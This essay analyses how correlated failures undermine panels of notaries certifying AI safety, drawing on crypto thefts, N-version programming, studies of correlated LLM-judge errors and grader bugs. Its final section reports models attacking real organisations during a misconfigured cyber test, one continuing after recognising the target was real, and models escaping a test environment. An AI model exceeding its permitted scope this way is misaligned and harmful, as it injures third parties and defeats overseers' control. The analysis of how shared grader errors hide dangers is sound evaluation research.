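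The other four validators were not at fault, but they could not help because a 5-of-9 rule does not require anyone to consult them. If the bridge had counted Sky Mavis's four keys as one vote, the thief would have held two votes out of six, assuming the other four validators belonged to separate organisations.

Sky Mavis responded by raising the threshold to eight. A thief with the same five keys would then have needed three more, but any two validators could have halted withdrawals by going offline. The higher threshold helped only because Sky Mavis had no access to the other four keys, and it would have done nothing if the company had controlled eight.

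Nobody at Sky Mavis noticed the theft for six days, although both withdrawals were on a public blockchain. The company had no proper system for tracking large outflows. According to Ronin's *Community Alert*, it found out on 29 March after a user was unable to withdraw 5,000 ether.

### Bybit: several signers and one screen

Thieves robbed the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit on 21 February 2025 without needing its keys. Bybit kept a large store of ether in a wallet that required at least three people to approve each transaction, according to NCC Group's *In depth technical analysis of the Bybit hack*. The signers prepared and reviewed transactions on a web page run by Safe, whose wallet software many exchanges and investors use.

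The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025) reported that the attackers got into a Safe developer's computer and used it to add malicious code to the page. The code specifically targeted Bybit's wallet. The signers saw what looked like a routine internal transfer, but the transaction they approved gave the attackers control of the wallet. The thieves took about $1.5 billion, and the FBI attributed the attack to North Korean hackers. The security firm Sygnia found no sign that anyone had broken into Bybit's own systems, according to DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds*.

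Every signature was genuine and came from an authorised person. If Bybit had required ten signers instead of three, the attackers would have had no extra work as long as all ten used the same page.

The signers could have checked the transaction another way, because the hardware devices that held their keys receive the actual transaction and can display it on their own screens. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reports that they approved it without verifying its full details there. A separate display gives little protection when signers skip it, as they commonly do because such devices often show long strings of characters that few people can interpret.

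Using separate computers might not have protected them either. Four months earlier, thieves had taken about $50 million from Radiant Capital, a lending service whose wallet required approval from three of eleven signers. Radiant's developers used different computers, but someone posing as a former contractor sent one developer a file, which infected several of the computers after the developer shared it with colleagues for comment. The malware showed each signer a legitimate transaction on the screen while sending a different one to the hardware device.

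Notaries who sign model certificates through a shared website would be vulnerable to the same trick. The site could show each notary the hash of the checkpoint it tested while sending the hash of a different checkpoint to its signing device. Each notary should therefore write the statement it intends to sign on its own computer, using the hash it calculated from its own copy of the files, and set its software to reject any signing request that doesn't match that statement. This comparison has to be automatic, because Bybit's signers could have made it by hand but didn't.

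## How to calculate the effect of shared dependencies

In each of the Ronin and Bybit thefts, the thieves got all the approvals they needed by breaking into one company. A panel of notaries can look for the same weakness in advance by listing what its members share. If it can also estimate how often a shared fault occurs, it can calculate how much assurance several signatures provide.

### Listing what can fail together

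A threshold rule assumes that at most f notaries are corrupt, and it treats every group of f alike. Malkhi and Reiter instead list fail-prone sets, groups whose members might all fail together. They assume that all members faulty at any one time belong to a single set on the list. The list could contain every pair, which is the usual threshold assumption with f = 2, or it could reflect known facts, such as which servers have the same administrator, location, hardware or software. According to *Asymmetric Distributed Trust* (2019), Hirt and Maurer introduced the same idea independently. They used it in *Player simulation and general adversary structures in perfect multiparty computation*, which is about joint computation among people who do not trust each other.

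For a panel of notaries, the list can come from a table of dependencies. Suppose A to E turn out to share four:

| Dependency | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test vendor | ● | | ● | ● | |
| Cloud provider | ● | ● | | | |
| Signing library | | ● | | | ● |
| Funder | | | | ● | ● |

Each row is a fail-prone set. Someone who takes over the test vendor can make a dangerous checkpoint pass the tests at A, C and D, which will then sign in good faith. Those three signatures satisfy a 3-of-5 rule, so the attacker has to compromise only one dependency.

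An analyst can find this number for any panel by checking whether any single row has at least t marks, then whether any two rows together cover at least t notaries, then any three rows, and so on. A panel with 20 dependencies has 190 pairs of rows and 1,140 groups of three, so a computer can check them all quickly.

If D wrote its own test software, no row would have more than two marks. The attacker would then have to compromise two dependencies, for example the vendor and the cloud provider, which together reach A, B and C. Requiring all five signatures without changing D's software would also force the attacker to compromise two dependencies, the vendor and the signing library, but it would let any one notary block every certificate.

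The marks carry different risks. A corrupt signing library could leak keys and let an attacker sign anything, but a corrupt test vendor cannot affect a statement about a checkpoint's hash. The panel therefore needs a separate table for each kind of statement. It should also estimate how hard each dependency would be to attack, since two badly protected suppliers may be easier targets than a single well-protected one.

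Malkhi and Reiter warn that publishing the list of fail-prone sets shows attackers which servers to attack. They designed quorums whose users do not need to know the list, but these require at least 5f servers to withstand any f failures. Readers of a safety certificate need to know what the notaries share, so a panel should publish its table and withhold only details that mainly help intruders, such as software versions.

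### Quorums that fit the list

With the original table, no rule can prevent both forgery and blocking. If the signing library fails, B and E cannot sign, so A, C and D must be able to issue certificates alone. But all three depend on the test vendor, which could then cause a false certificate. The same problem arises whenever two fail-prone sets together include every notary.

Ruling out contradictory certificates as well is harder. Malkhi and Reiter proved that this is possible only if no three fail-prone sets together include every member, a condition that *Symmetry all the way down* (2026) still uses. When the fail-prone sets are all groups of f of the n members, the condition becomes n > 3f.

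Suppose the panel removes most of its shared dependencies, leaving only one that links A with B and another that links A with C. The fail-prone sets are now {A, B}, {A, C}, {D} and {E}, and no three of them include all five notaries. *Consensus Beyond Thresholds* (2020) describes a simple way to choose the quorums, which is to take everyone outside each fail-prone set:

| If these fail | These can still issue a certificate |
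|---|---|
| A and B | C, D and E |
| A and C | B, D and E |
| D | A, B, C and E |
| E | A, B, C and D |

Any two of these quorums share at least two members, and no failure on the list corrupts all of the members they share, so the panel cannot issue two contradictory certificates.

No simple threshold would work as well for these five notaries. With a 3-of-5 threshold, a corrupt A could help a developer obtain two contradictory certificates. With a 4-of-5 threshold, the panel could not certify anything if A and B failed. A threshold rule would need a panel of seven to avoid both problems when any two notaries failed.

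The drawback is that readers' software must check a more complicated rule. Long lists can also slow down joint computations. *Efficient General-Adversary Multi-Party Computation* compares methods in which the amount of communication grows with the number of sets on the list, or with the square or cube of that number. The slowdown hardly matters for five notaries, because a list in which no set contains another can have at most ten sets.

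When members fall into separate clusters and only one cluster fails at a time, Malkhi and Reiter have a simpler rule that counts each cluster as one member. With five clusters, for example, four have to agree. At Ronin, under this rule, all five stolen keys would have been in one cluster, but only if somebody had remembered that Sky Mavis still had access to the fifth.

### One fault that misleads everyone

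A dependency table shows which notaries could fail together but not how often they will. That frequency matters most for honest mistakes. Suppose again that each notary wrongly passes 10% of unsafe checkpoints, but that 2% of unsafe checkpoints mislead all five, perhaps because of a flaw in a testing method they all use. Each notary's separate error rate on the other 98% must then be 0.08 / 0.98, or about 8.2%, to keep its total at 10%.

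The chance of at least three separate errors is then about 0.0048, so the chance of a false 3-of-5 certificate is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0048, or about 0.025. This is nearly three times the 0.0086 for independent notaries. The chance of a false unanimous certificate is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082⁵, or about 0.02, which is 2,000 times the figure for independent notaries.

The result is different if the fault affects only some of the notaries. The last column of the table shows the case where the fault misleads A, C and D, while B and E make all their mistakes independently.

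| Rule | No shared fault | Fault misleads all five | Fault misleads A, C and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.046% | 2.0% | 0.41% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 2.0% | 0.021% |

If the fault misleads every notary, no threshold can bring the risk below 2%. If it misleads only three, requiring a fourth signature lowers the risk a great deal, because that signature has to come from B or E.

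A fault that misleads every assessor also makes a higher threshold harder to justify. With such a fault, moving from 3 of 5 to 4 of 5 prevents only 45 false certifications in every 10,000 unsafe checkpoints, compared with 81 without the fault. The move adds the same number of wrongful refusals in both cases, provided the assessors' mistakes about safe checkpoints remain independent. If one checkpoint in ten is unsafe, the higher threshold is worthwhile only when a false certification does at least 146 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal, compared with 81 times without the fault.

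Reducing the shared fault would help the panel more than requiring a fourth signature. Halving the fault to 1%, without improving any notary's total error rate, would lower the risk of a false 3-of-5 certificate from 2.5% to 1.6%. Requiring a fourth signature would lower the risk only to 2.0% and would make wrongful refusals more common.

Proving that no such fault exists is much harder. If the notaries were independent, they would unanimously pass about one unsafe checkpoint in 100,000. To confirm a rate that low with 95% confidence, they would have to review about 300,000 checkpoints already known to be unsafe without unanimously passing any of them. Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion about software that must almost never fail in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argue that experiments cannot establish independence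 at such low failure rates, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it.

### Twenty-seven programs for the same job

People can make the same mistakes even if they share no tools and never speak to each other. The best-known evidence comes from N-version programming, in which several teams write a program to the same specification and the programs vote on each answer. Its supporters expected separately written programs to fail independently.

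Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this expectation in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, a different set for each student, before it entered the experiment.

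Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million random cases. They compared the results with those of another program, which had already been through several million tests. The students' programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in fewer than 1% of cases.

But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened in only about 127 cases. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, far too large to be chance. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

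All the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had found by then involved programs from both universities, so the students' backgrounds do not explain them. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. The most experienced real-time programmer made several of the same mistakes as other students.

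Voting still helped. Knight and Leveson report in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that a single program failed in about 700 cases per million on average, and a group of three in about 40. If the programs had failed independently, a group of three would have failed in about one case per million.

The reply answered Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at UCLA, and several of his former students. They had dismissed the experiment as a class assignment with too little testing and a "casual programming process", and said that their own study, which followed a stricter process, had found very few identical faults. Knight and Leveson responded that programs with different faults can still fail on the same case, and that the UCLA team had not tested whether failures were independent. They added that UCLA's 64-page specification prescribed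 so much of the design that the programs had little room to differ.

A larger study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991), supported Knight and Leveson. A NASA-led team that included one of the critics, John Kelly, tested 20 programs from four universities. The programs were written by a method close to the one UCLA recommended, and the team again found that failures were not independent.

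N-version programming can still be useful. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the program they had studied and said that more versions might still achieve the required reliability. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, found clear evidence that several versions are more reliable than one, but no agreement on how much more. The question has become practical again because language models can write extra versions cheaply, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with this.

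### Why separate teams fail on the same cases

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how this could happen. Some cases are harder than others. Let θ be the share of all programmers who would get a particular case wrong. If two programmers work separately, the chance that both get that case wrong is θ². Averaged over all cases, the chance of a double failure is

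average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

If two programs failed independently, the probability that both fail on a randomly chosen case would be (average of θ)², where θ is the probability that a program fails on a given case. The actual probability is higher by the variance of θ, which is zero only if every case is equally difficult. Separately written programs will therefore fail together more often than independence predicts whenever some cases are harder than others.

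The same reasoning applies to notaries. Suppose one unsafe checkpoint in ten is hard to recognise, and each notary wrongly passes 48.6% of these and 5.7% of the other unsafe checkpoints, which averages 10%. Even if the notaries share no tools, funders or suppliers, the chance of a false 3-of-5 certificate rises from 0.86% to 4.9%, about twice the risk from the 2% shared fault.

Adding assessors makes a panel less reliable on cases that most assessors get wrong. If 60% of qualified assessors would pass a certain kind of dangerous checkpoint, a 3-of-5 panel will pass it 68% of the time, and a larger panel voting by majority will pass it more often. Eckhardt and Lee give an example in which a system is most reliable with seven software versions and becomes less reliable as more are added.

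In another of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the average program fails once in 5,000 cases, and the designers want a failure rate below one in a billion. They would need five versions if failures were independent, but 17 if difficulty varied as Eckhardt and Lee assumed. The assumed pattern of difficulty was only an illustration, because nobody had yet measured a real one.

Using different methods can make assessors less likely to fail together, because a case that is hard for one method may be easy for another. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extends the model to versions developed with different methods and shows that they can, in theory, fail together less often than if their failures were independent.

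Suppose half of all unsafe checkpoints are dangerous because of their biology capabilities and half because of their hacking capabilities. Assessor A specializes in biology and misses 2% of the biological dangers and 18% of the hacking dangers. Assessor B is the reverse, so each misses 10% overall. For either kind of danger, the chance that both miss it is 0.02 × 0.18, or 0.36%. It would be 1% if their errors were independent and each still missed 10% overall, and 1.64% if both were biology specialists like A.

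These gains depend on the quorum rule, because a majority can outvote the one specialist who notices a danger. Littlewood and Miller found the best way to distribute methods for certain systems that work as long as any one version is right. Such systems correspond to a unanimous rule for certificates. For systems in which two of three versions must be right, they found no simple answer without assumptions that nobody could check in practice.

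Notaries can also lose this variety over time. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes how debugging makes each software version more reliable but may make the versions more alike. If all the notaries improved their methods using the same set of known failures, each might become more accurate, but the panel might improve less than its individual members.

### The effective number of assessors

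The effective number of assessors summarises all this dependence. It is the number of fully independent assessors whose average judgement would be as precise as the panel's.

Suppose n assessors each estimate how risky a model is. Their errors all have the same variance, σ², which measures how widely they spread. The correlation between any two assessors' errors is ρ, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they are always the same. The error in the panel's average then has a variance of

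[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n.

The first term in the brackets comes from the individual errors. The second comes from the pairs, of which there are n(n − 1) if A with B and B with A count separately. An average of m independent assessors would have a variance of σ²/m. The two are equal when

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With five assessors and a correlation (ρ) of 0.39, the effective number of independent assessors (m) is 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.39), or about two. Adding assessors soon makes little difference, because m can't exceed 1/ρ, which is about 2.6 here.

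Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, applies the same formula to biases that evaluators share. If the correlation is 0.9, twelve similarly trained evaluators reduce bias only about as well as 1.1 independent ones. Their random errors still average out, falling to 29% of one evaluator's, so their average looks precise even though it is almost as biased as one evaluator's opinion. Arbuzov notes that the same limit applies to panels of AI models used as judges.

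For pass-or-fail decisions, a panel can estimate the correlation between two assessors' errors by counting how often they make the same ones. Suppose assessors A and B each wrongly pass 100 of 1,000 unsafe test cases. If their errors were independent, they would both pass about 10 of the same cases. If they both pass 45, the correlation is (0.045 − 0.1²) / (0.1 × 0.9), or 0.39. Nobody has 1,000 frontier checkpoints known to be unsafe, so the panel would have to use substitutes, such as smaller models with deliberately planted dangers.

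Condorcet's jury theorem holds that if voters judge independently and each is right more than half the time, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right. In 1992, Krishna Ladha showed that this conclusion survives some correlation, as long as the average covariance between voters is small enough. The fault that misleads every notary on 2% of unsafe checkpoints violates this condition, so even a thousand notaries voting by majority would pass at least 2% of unsafe checkpoints.

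Kaniovski (2008) studied juries in which all members are equally competent and equally correlated. Positive correlation makes such a jury less reliable. Adding members can reduce its reliability further until the jury reaches a certain size, after which more members help. Owen (1986) argued that when voters fall into groups whose members tend to agree, it can be better to let each group decide and then count the groups' votes. This resembles Malkhi and Reiter's rule of counting a cluster as one member.

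### When the effective number misleads

The effective number describes the precision of an average, but a certificate depends on whether at least t notaries make the same mistake. The correlation between pairs does not determine this. In the example with the 2% shared fault and the one with hard checkpoints, each notary errs 10% of the time and the correlation between any two is about 0.18. Both panels therefore count as 2.9 assessors, but their risks of false certification are quite different:

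| Rule | 2% fault misleads all five | One checkpoint in ten is hard |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| 5 of 5 | 2.0% | 0.27% |

Raising the threshold barely reduces the risk for the panel with the shared fault but greatly reduces it for the other panel. Someone who knew only the effective number could not tell which panel they had. Eckhardt and Lee had similar doubts about using a single correlation coefficient, because the chance that versions fail together probably varies from case to case.

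The formula also assumes that every pair of assessors is about equally correlated. Suppose A, C and D run the same test program and always make the same mistakes, while B and E are independent of everyone else. Three of the ten pairs have a correlation of 1 and the rest have 0, so the average is 0.3 and the effective number is about 2.3. But under a 3-of-5 rule, A, C and D can issue a certificate by themselves, and B and E cannot issue one without them. The panel therefore certifies 10% of unsafe checkpoints, the same share as A would alone.

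Measured correlations are even less useful against a deliberate attack. Five notaries might use the same signing library for years without it causing an error. If their safety judgements were independent, the correlation would be zero and the effective number of notaries would be five, but an attacker who corrupted the library could sign in all their names. The dependency table would show this risk, because the library would have a mark under every notary.

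## Errors shared by the models and test software that assessors use

Assessors increasingly use AI models to test other AI models, and researchers have begun to measure how often such models make the same mistakes. The results give a rough idea of how much assurance a panel loses when its assessors rely, for part of their work, on models that share errors.

### Where language models do the assessors' work

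Testing one frontier checkpoint can produce thousands of transcripts, more than a small team can prepare and read. Language models can take over at least four parts of this work.

Language models write test cases. For *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues at Amazon (2026) used them to write 12,726 product descriptions, each with a claim about the product and a label for whether the text supported the claim. The researchers estimated that about 9.5% of the labels were wrong before anyone checked them. Models also play the people an AI system would deal with, such as an airline customer who wants to change a flight. They grade transcripts, for example by deciding whether a reply would help someone make a weapon. They also search for bad behaviour. One method, described on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, looks for kinds of request that reliably make a model act against its intended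 character.

If notaries A, C and D all use the same model as a grader, that model belongs in their dependency table alongside the test vendor. Using three different models removes this entry, but the notaries gain little if those models make the same mistakes.

### Nine judges worth two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. One hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli counted a model as wrong when it disagreed with their most common answer. By this standard, the models were wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs.

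The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to only about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was correct on 72% of the pairs, while nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been correct on 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

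The nine models gave the same answer for 319 pairs, and 29 of those answers were wrong, so a unanimous verdict was right 90.9% of the time. If the models' errors had been independent, it would have been right more than 99.9% of the time.

Kohli found much the same on three other datasets:

| Task | Effective judges | Panel of nine | Best single judge | Panel if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
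| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Likelier explanation (AlphaNLI) | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Better of two replies (RewardBench) | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The best single judge matched or beat the panel every time, although nobody can pick out the best judge without knowing the right answers.

Eckhardt and Lee showed that hard cases can make even separate assessors fail together, so Kohli sorted the sentence pairs by how much the human labellers disagreed. Human disagreement explained only 6.8% of the gap between 72% and 94%, or 13.5% with a finer sorting. Some pairs may still be hard for models and easy for people, which would produce the same pattern. Some of the "errors" may also be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models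 were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges.

The obvious remedies did not work. Keeping only the best model from each developer lowered the effective number to 1.9, because the best models tended to fail on the same pairs. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. Dropping Gemini 2.5 Pro made the panel 1.3 percentage points more accurate. Kohli also tried more sophisticated ways of combining the votes, but the stable ones closed at most 11% of the gap on any dataset.

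People seemed to differ from one another more than models did. Ten human labels for each item were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent labels. This estimate is rough because Kohli drew the labels from a pool instead of tracking the same people across items.

A panel with a low effective number of judges can still be reliable if its task is easy enough. To check their product labels, Scarinci and colleagues created 21 judges by giving models from seven developers three different prompts each. The correlation between the judges' errors was 0.36, so together they were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. The majority vote matched the final labels 95% of the time, and no single judge did better. An expert reviewed 100 of the unanimous verdicts and overturned none, so the error rate among unanimous verdicts is unlikely to exceed about 3%.

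The 95% figure is somewhat inflated, because the team accepted most labels without human review when the panel agreed with them. The judges also had a simpler task, such as checking whether a product description says a laptop stand is silver. Varying the developer helped more than varying the prompt. Three models from different developers with one prompt each were right 91.8% of the time, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts.

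### Better models make more similar mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared far more models. On one leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On another leaderboard, which had 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

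Kim and colleagues found that when two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same answer if they shared a developer or an underlying architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often on their wrong answers, even when their developers and architectures differed. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A dependency table based on public information would have listed the two as separate.

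Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found, using a different measure, that more accurate models make more similar mistakes (*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*). Their score is 0 when two models agree only as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 when they agree completely. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The difficulty of the questions explained little of the trend.

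Neither study includes the frontier models of late 2026 or shows that greater capability causes the similarity. The trend is still a concern for notaries, who would naturally choose the most capable models available as graders.

Similarity between models can also bias grading. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade written answers from 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

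Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrate weaker models, because they accept wrong answers that they would also have given. They underrate stronger models, because they reject correct answers to questions they would get wrong. A frontier checkpoint may well be stronger than its judge. In a test of dangerous knowledge without an answer key, the judge could then mark working instructions as useless, and every assessor using a similar judge would conclude that the checkpoint was safer than it is.

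### When two models accept the same false claim

Two models can accept the same false claim because each is often wrong or because their mistakes tend to coincide. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate these two causes. If one model accepts a share p₁ of false claims, the other accepts a share p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the share that both accept is

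p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

If the two models' errors were independent, both models would accept a false claim with probability p₁p₂. The rest of the overlap comes from correlation. Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims and the correlation is 0.36. Both models then accept 9.8% of false claims, with 4 percentage points from p₁p₂ and 5.8 from correlation. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 would reduce the total to 8.2%. Lowering each model's error rate to 15% with the correlation still at 0.36 would reduce it to 6.8%.

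The error rates p₁ and p₂ alone also limit the share of unsafe checkpoints that both notaries pass. Under these limits, known as Fréchet bounds, the share is at most the smaller of p₁ and p₂ and at least p₁ + p₂ − 1, or zero if that is negative. With error rates of 10% and 5%, it can be anything from 0% to 5%, while independence would give 0.5%. The upper limit also holds for larger groups, so a panel that requires every signature cannot pass unsafe checkpoints more often than its most accurate notary would alone.

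Gorbett and colleagues measured these quantities for 15 open-weight models from five families on five sets of true and false claims. They compared families using probes, simple classifiers trained to read from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. With one kind of probe, the average correlation was 0.36 for two models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families, but joint acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, the correlation was again lower across families (0.35 instead of 0.42), but joint acceptance was slightly higher (8.9% instead of 8.4%).

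Part of this increase came from two less accurate models, which appeared only in mixed pairs because each was the only model from its family. Without them, the second kind of probe gave 8.4% in both cases. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a notary would learn much more by testing a particular pair of models than by checking who made them.

Such tests usually require known answers, but Gorbett and colleagues can prove some shared errors without them. They give two models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both statements, they share an error, because one of the statements must be false.

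In the paper's worked example, two models judge 100 pairs, each containing a statement and its negation. Both models accept the false statement in 10 pairs. In six of those, they also both accept the true statement, and this contradiction lets the check prove six shared errors. In the other four, both models reject the true statement, which the check cannot distinguish from agreement on the truth. On three real datasets, typically 8% to 37% of the statements that two models both accepted in yes-or-no answers were false, but the check could prove an error rate of only 2% to 11%. Notaries could use the check on their graders by asking whether a reply would help an attacker and, separately, whether it would not.

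### Why scores cannot reveal an error that all judges share

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that judges' scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the judges share. In the paper's model, each score is the true quality of a reply plus the judge's error, apart from constant offsets. If the true quality of each reply changed by some amount, and every judge's error on that reply changed by the opposite amount, all the scores would stay the same, and so would the disagreements between judges. The amounts can differ between replies, provided they average zero.

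For example, three judges might rate the safety of a reply at 8, 8 and 7 out of 10. If its true safety is 8, one judge was one point too strict. If it is 4, the judges were too generous by 4, 4 and 3 points. Averaging the scores, weighting them or measuring how far they differ cannot distinguish these cases.

The test with opposite statements avoids this limit because exactly one of the two statements is true, a fact that doesn't depend on the scores. Without such a fact, the judges need an outside measurement of quality, which can have its own errors. Afrin and Shihab show that random noise in this measurement looks exactly like an error that all the judges share. They can remove this effect by using two outside measurements with unrelated errors.

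Such measurements may be hard to find. When two AI judges from different model families served as yardsticks, their rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on maths problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Most safety judgements are more like the open-ended prompts, on which the judges tended to disagree.

Shared errors also become more dangerous when a developer picks the highest-scoring of several variants. Afrin and Shihab show that, if very large errors are rare, the winner's score overstates its quality on average by at most √(2v ln K), apart from any constant offset. Here v measures the spread of the panel's average error and K is the number of variants. For five judges with a correlation of 0.39 and 27 variants, this limit is about 1.8 times one judge's typical error, compared with 1.1 times if the judges were independent.

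None of these studies measured teams of experts assessing a frontier model. The AI judges compared sentences, answered multiple-choice questions, checked product labels or assessed simple claims, and these tasks usually had an agreed answer. A notary's staff may also design new tests, read transcripts and question the developer. Two teams that do this work differently may share fewer errors than their AI graders do, or more if the developer misleads both. The figure of 2.2 judges is therefore a reason for caution about the work that notaries delegate to models, but it is not an estimate for a whole panel.

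Experts can check the graders independently by reading a random sample of transcripts. If 2% of the transcripts contain a danger that every grader misses, an expert who reads 200 has a 98% chance of reading at least one of them. If only one transcript in a thousand contains it, the chance is 18%, and in either case the expert also has to recognise the danger.

### Grading errors that raise no alarm

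Rule-based graders can also mislead several assessors at once, because assessors often run the same software. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) used the published records of two AI agent leaderboards, HAL and τ²-bench, to recalculate their results.

In one of HAL's tests, an agent changes flight reservations for a simulated customer. Nine models took the test with two agent programs, one for general use and one written for this test. On tasks involving the airline's database, the general program scored 13 percentage points lower, which suggested that versatility made it less accurate.

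The grader had skipped about half of the general program's conversations. The grader runs only if the agent takes an action that ends the conversation, such as transferring the customer to a human, or if the simulated customer sends a stop signal. The general program often sent a closing message and quit, and the simulated customer usually didn't respond with the signal. HAL recorded the ungraded conversations as failures. When Liu graded them by the test's own rule, the general program's score rose from 30% to 43%, and the gap disappeared.

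An error like this would be dangerous in a test of harmful abilities, where a low score is reassuring. If a model completed a hacking task but the grader never ran, the software would record a failure.

Liu found three other kinds of error:

- HAL's cost figures counted some model calls twice, which exactly doubled the reported usage in 70 of 134 runs.
- In 68% of 2,334 airline records, HAL listed the grader's actions as the agent's. In 58 records, the agent had not used any tools, but the record showed the complete correct solution.
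- A τ²-bench command for regrading old results misread four files and lowered their scores by 59 to 82 percentage points. It still printed a score for each.

Correct changes to test software can also make assessors disagree. An announced fix to τ²-bench's grading moved one model from ninth place to a tie for fifth. Two notaries using different versions of a grader could therefore score identical transcripts differently, even though neither had made a mistake.

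HAL's maintainers confirmed the errors in their leaderboard within five weeks and published warnings, but they had not corrected the archived figures by early November. Liu studied only two leaderboards, so nobody knows how common such errors are. But the search took only a few days and required no new model runs, and every error had produced a believable number.

Publishing the share of runs that the grader graded would have exposed the airline error immediately. Liu also recommends labelling each recorded action with who took it and naming the exact version of the grading software. A panel should go further and have at least one notary calculate the scores from the raw transcripts with its own code, since rerunning the published code reproduces its errors.

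### Inspect as common test software

Several assessors of frontier models use Inspect, an open-source framework that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, released in 2024. It runs a model through a set of tasks, records the transcripts and scores them. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, adopted Inspect later that year. METR, a nonprofit that measures how well models complete long tasks, has moved to it from its own system. If these three organisations served as notaries, a fault in Inspect's shared code could affect all of them, and three signatures are enough for a 3-of-5 certificate.

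Organisations that share Inspect may still run different tests, because each can write its own tasks and scoring rules. Shared software also makes it easier for one notary to rerun another's test, and a larger group of users is more likely to notice a fault. But many users may accept the same default settings. Liu cites an October 2026 survey in which the group behind HAL warned that wide adoption of a framework makes its default measures more influential.

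### The misconfigured test environment of July 2026

Agents also need a place to work during a test, such as a simulated company network, and developers sometimes hire outside firms to build one. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations during tests that Anthropic thought had no internet connection. Each test required the model to break into a fictional target and find hidden information. The environment belonged to Irregular, one of Anthropic's evaluation partners. Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

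In one exercise, a fictional company had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four separate runs, obtaining login credentials and access to several hundred rows of data. It continued after recognising that the system was real. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

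The earliest incident happened in April, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection until late July. OpenAI had just disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment, which prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its test runs. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach hadn't noticed the attacks either. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar objected that nothing in the company's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught the attacks.

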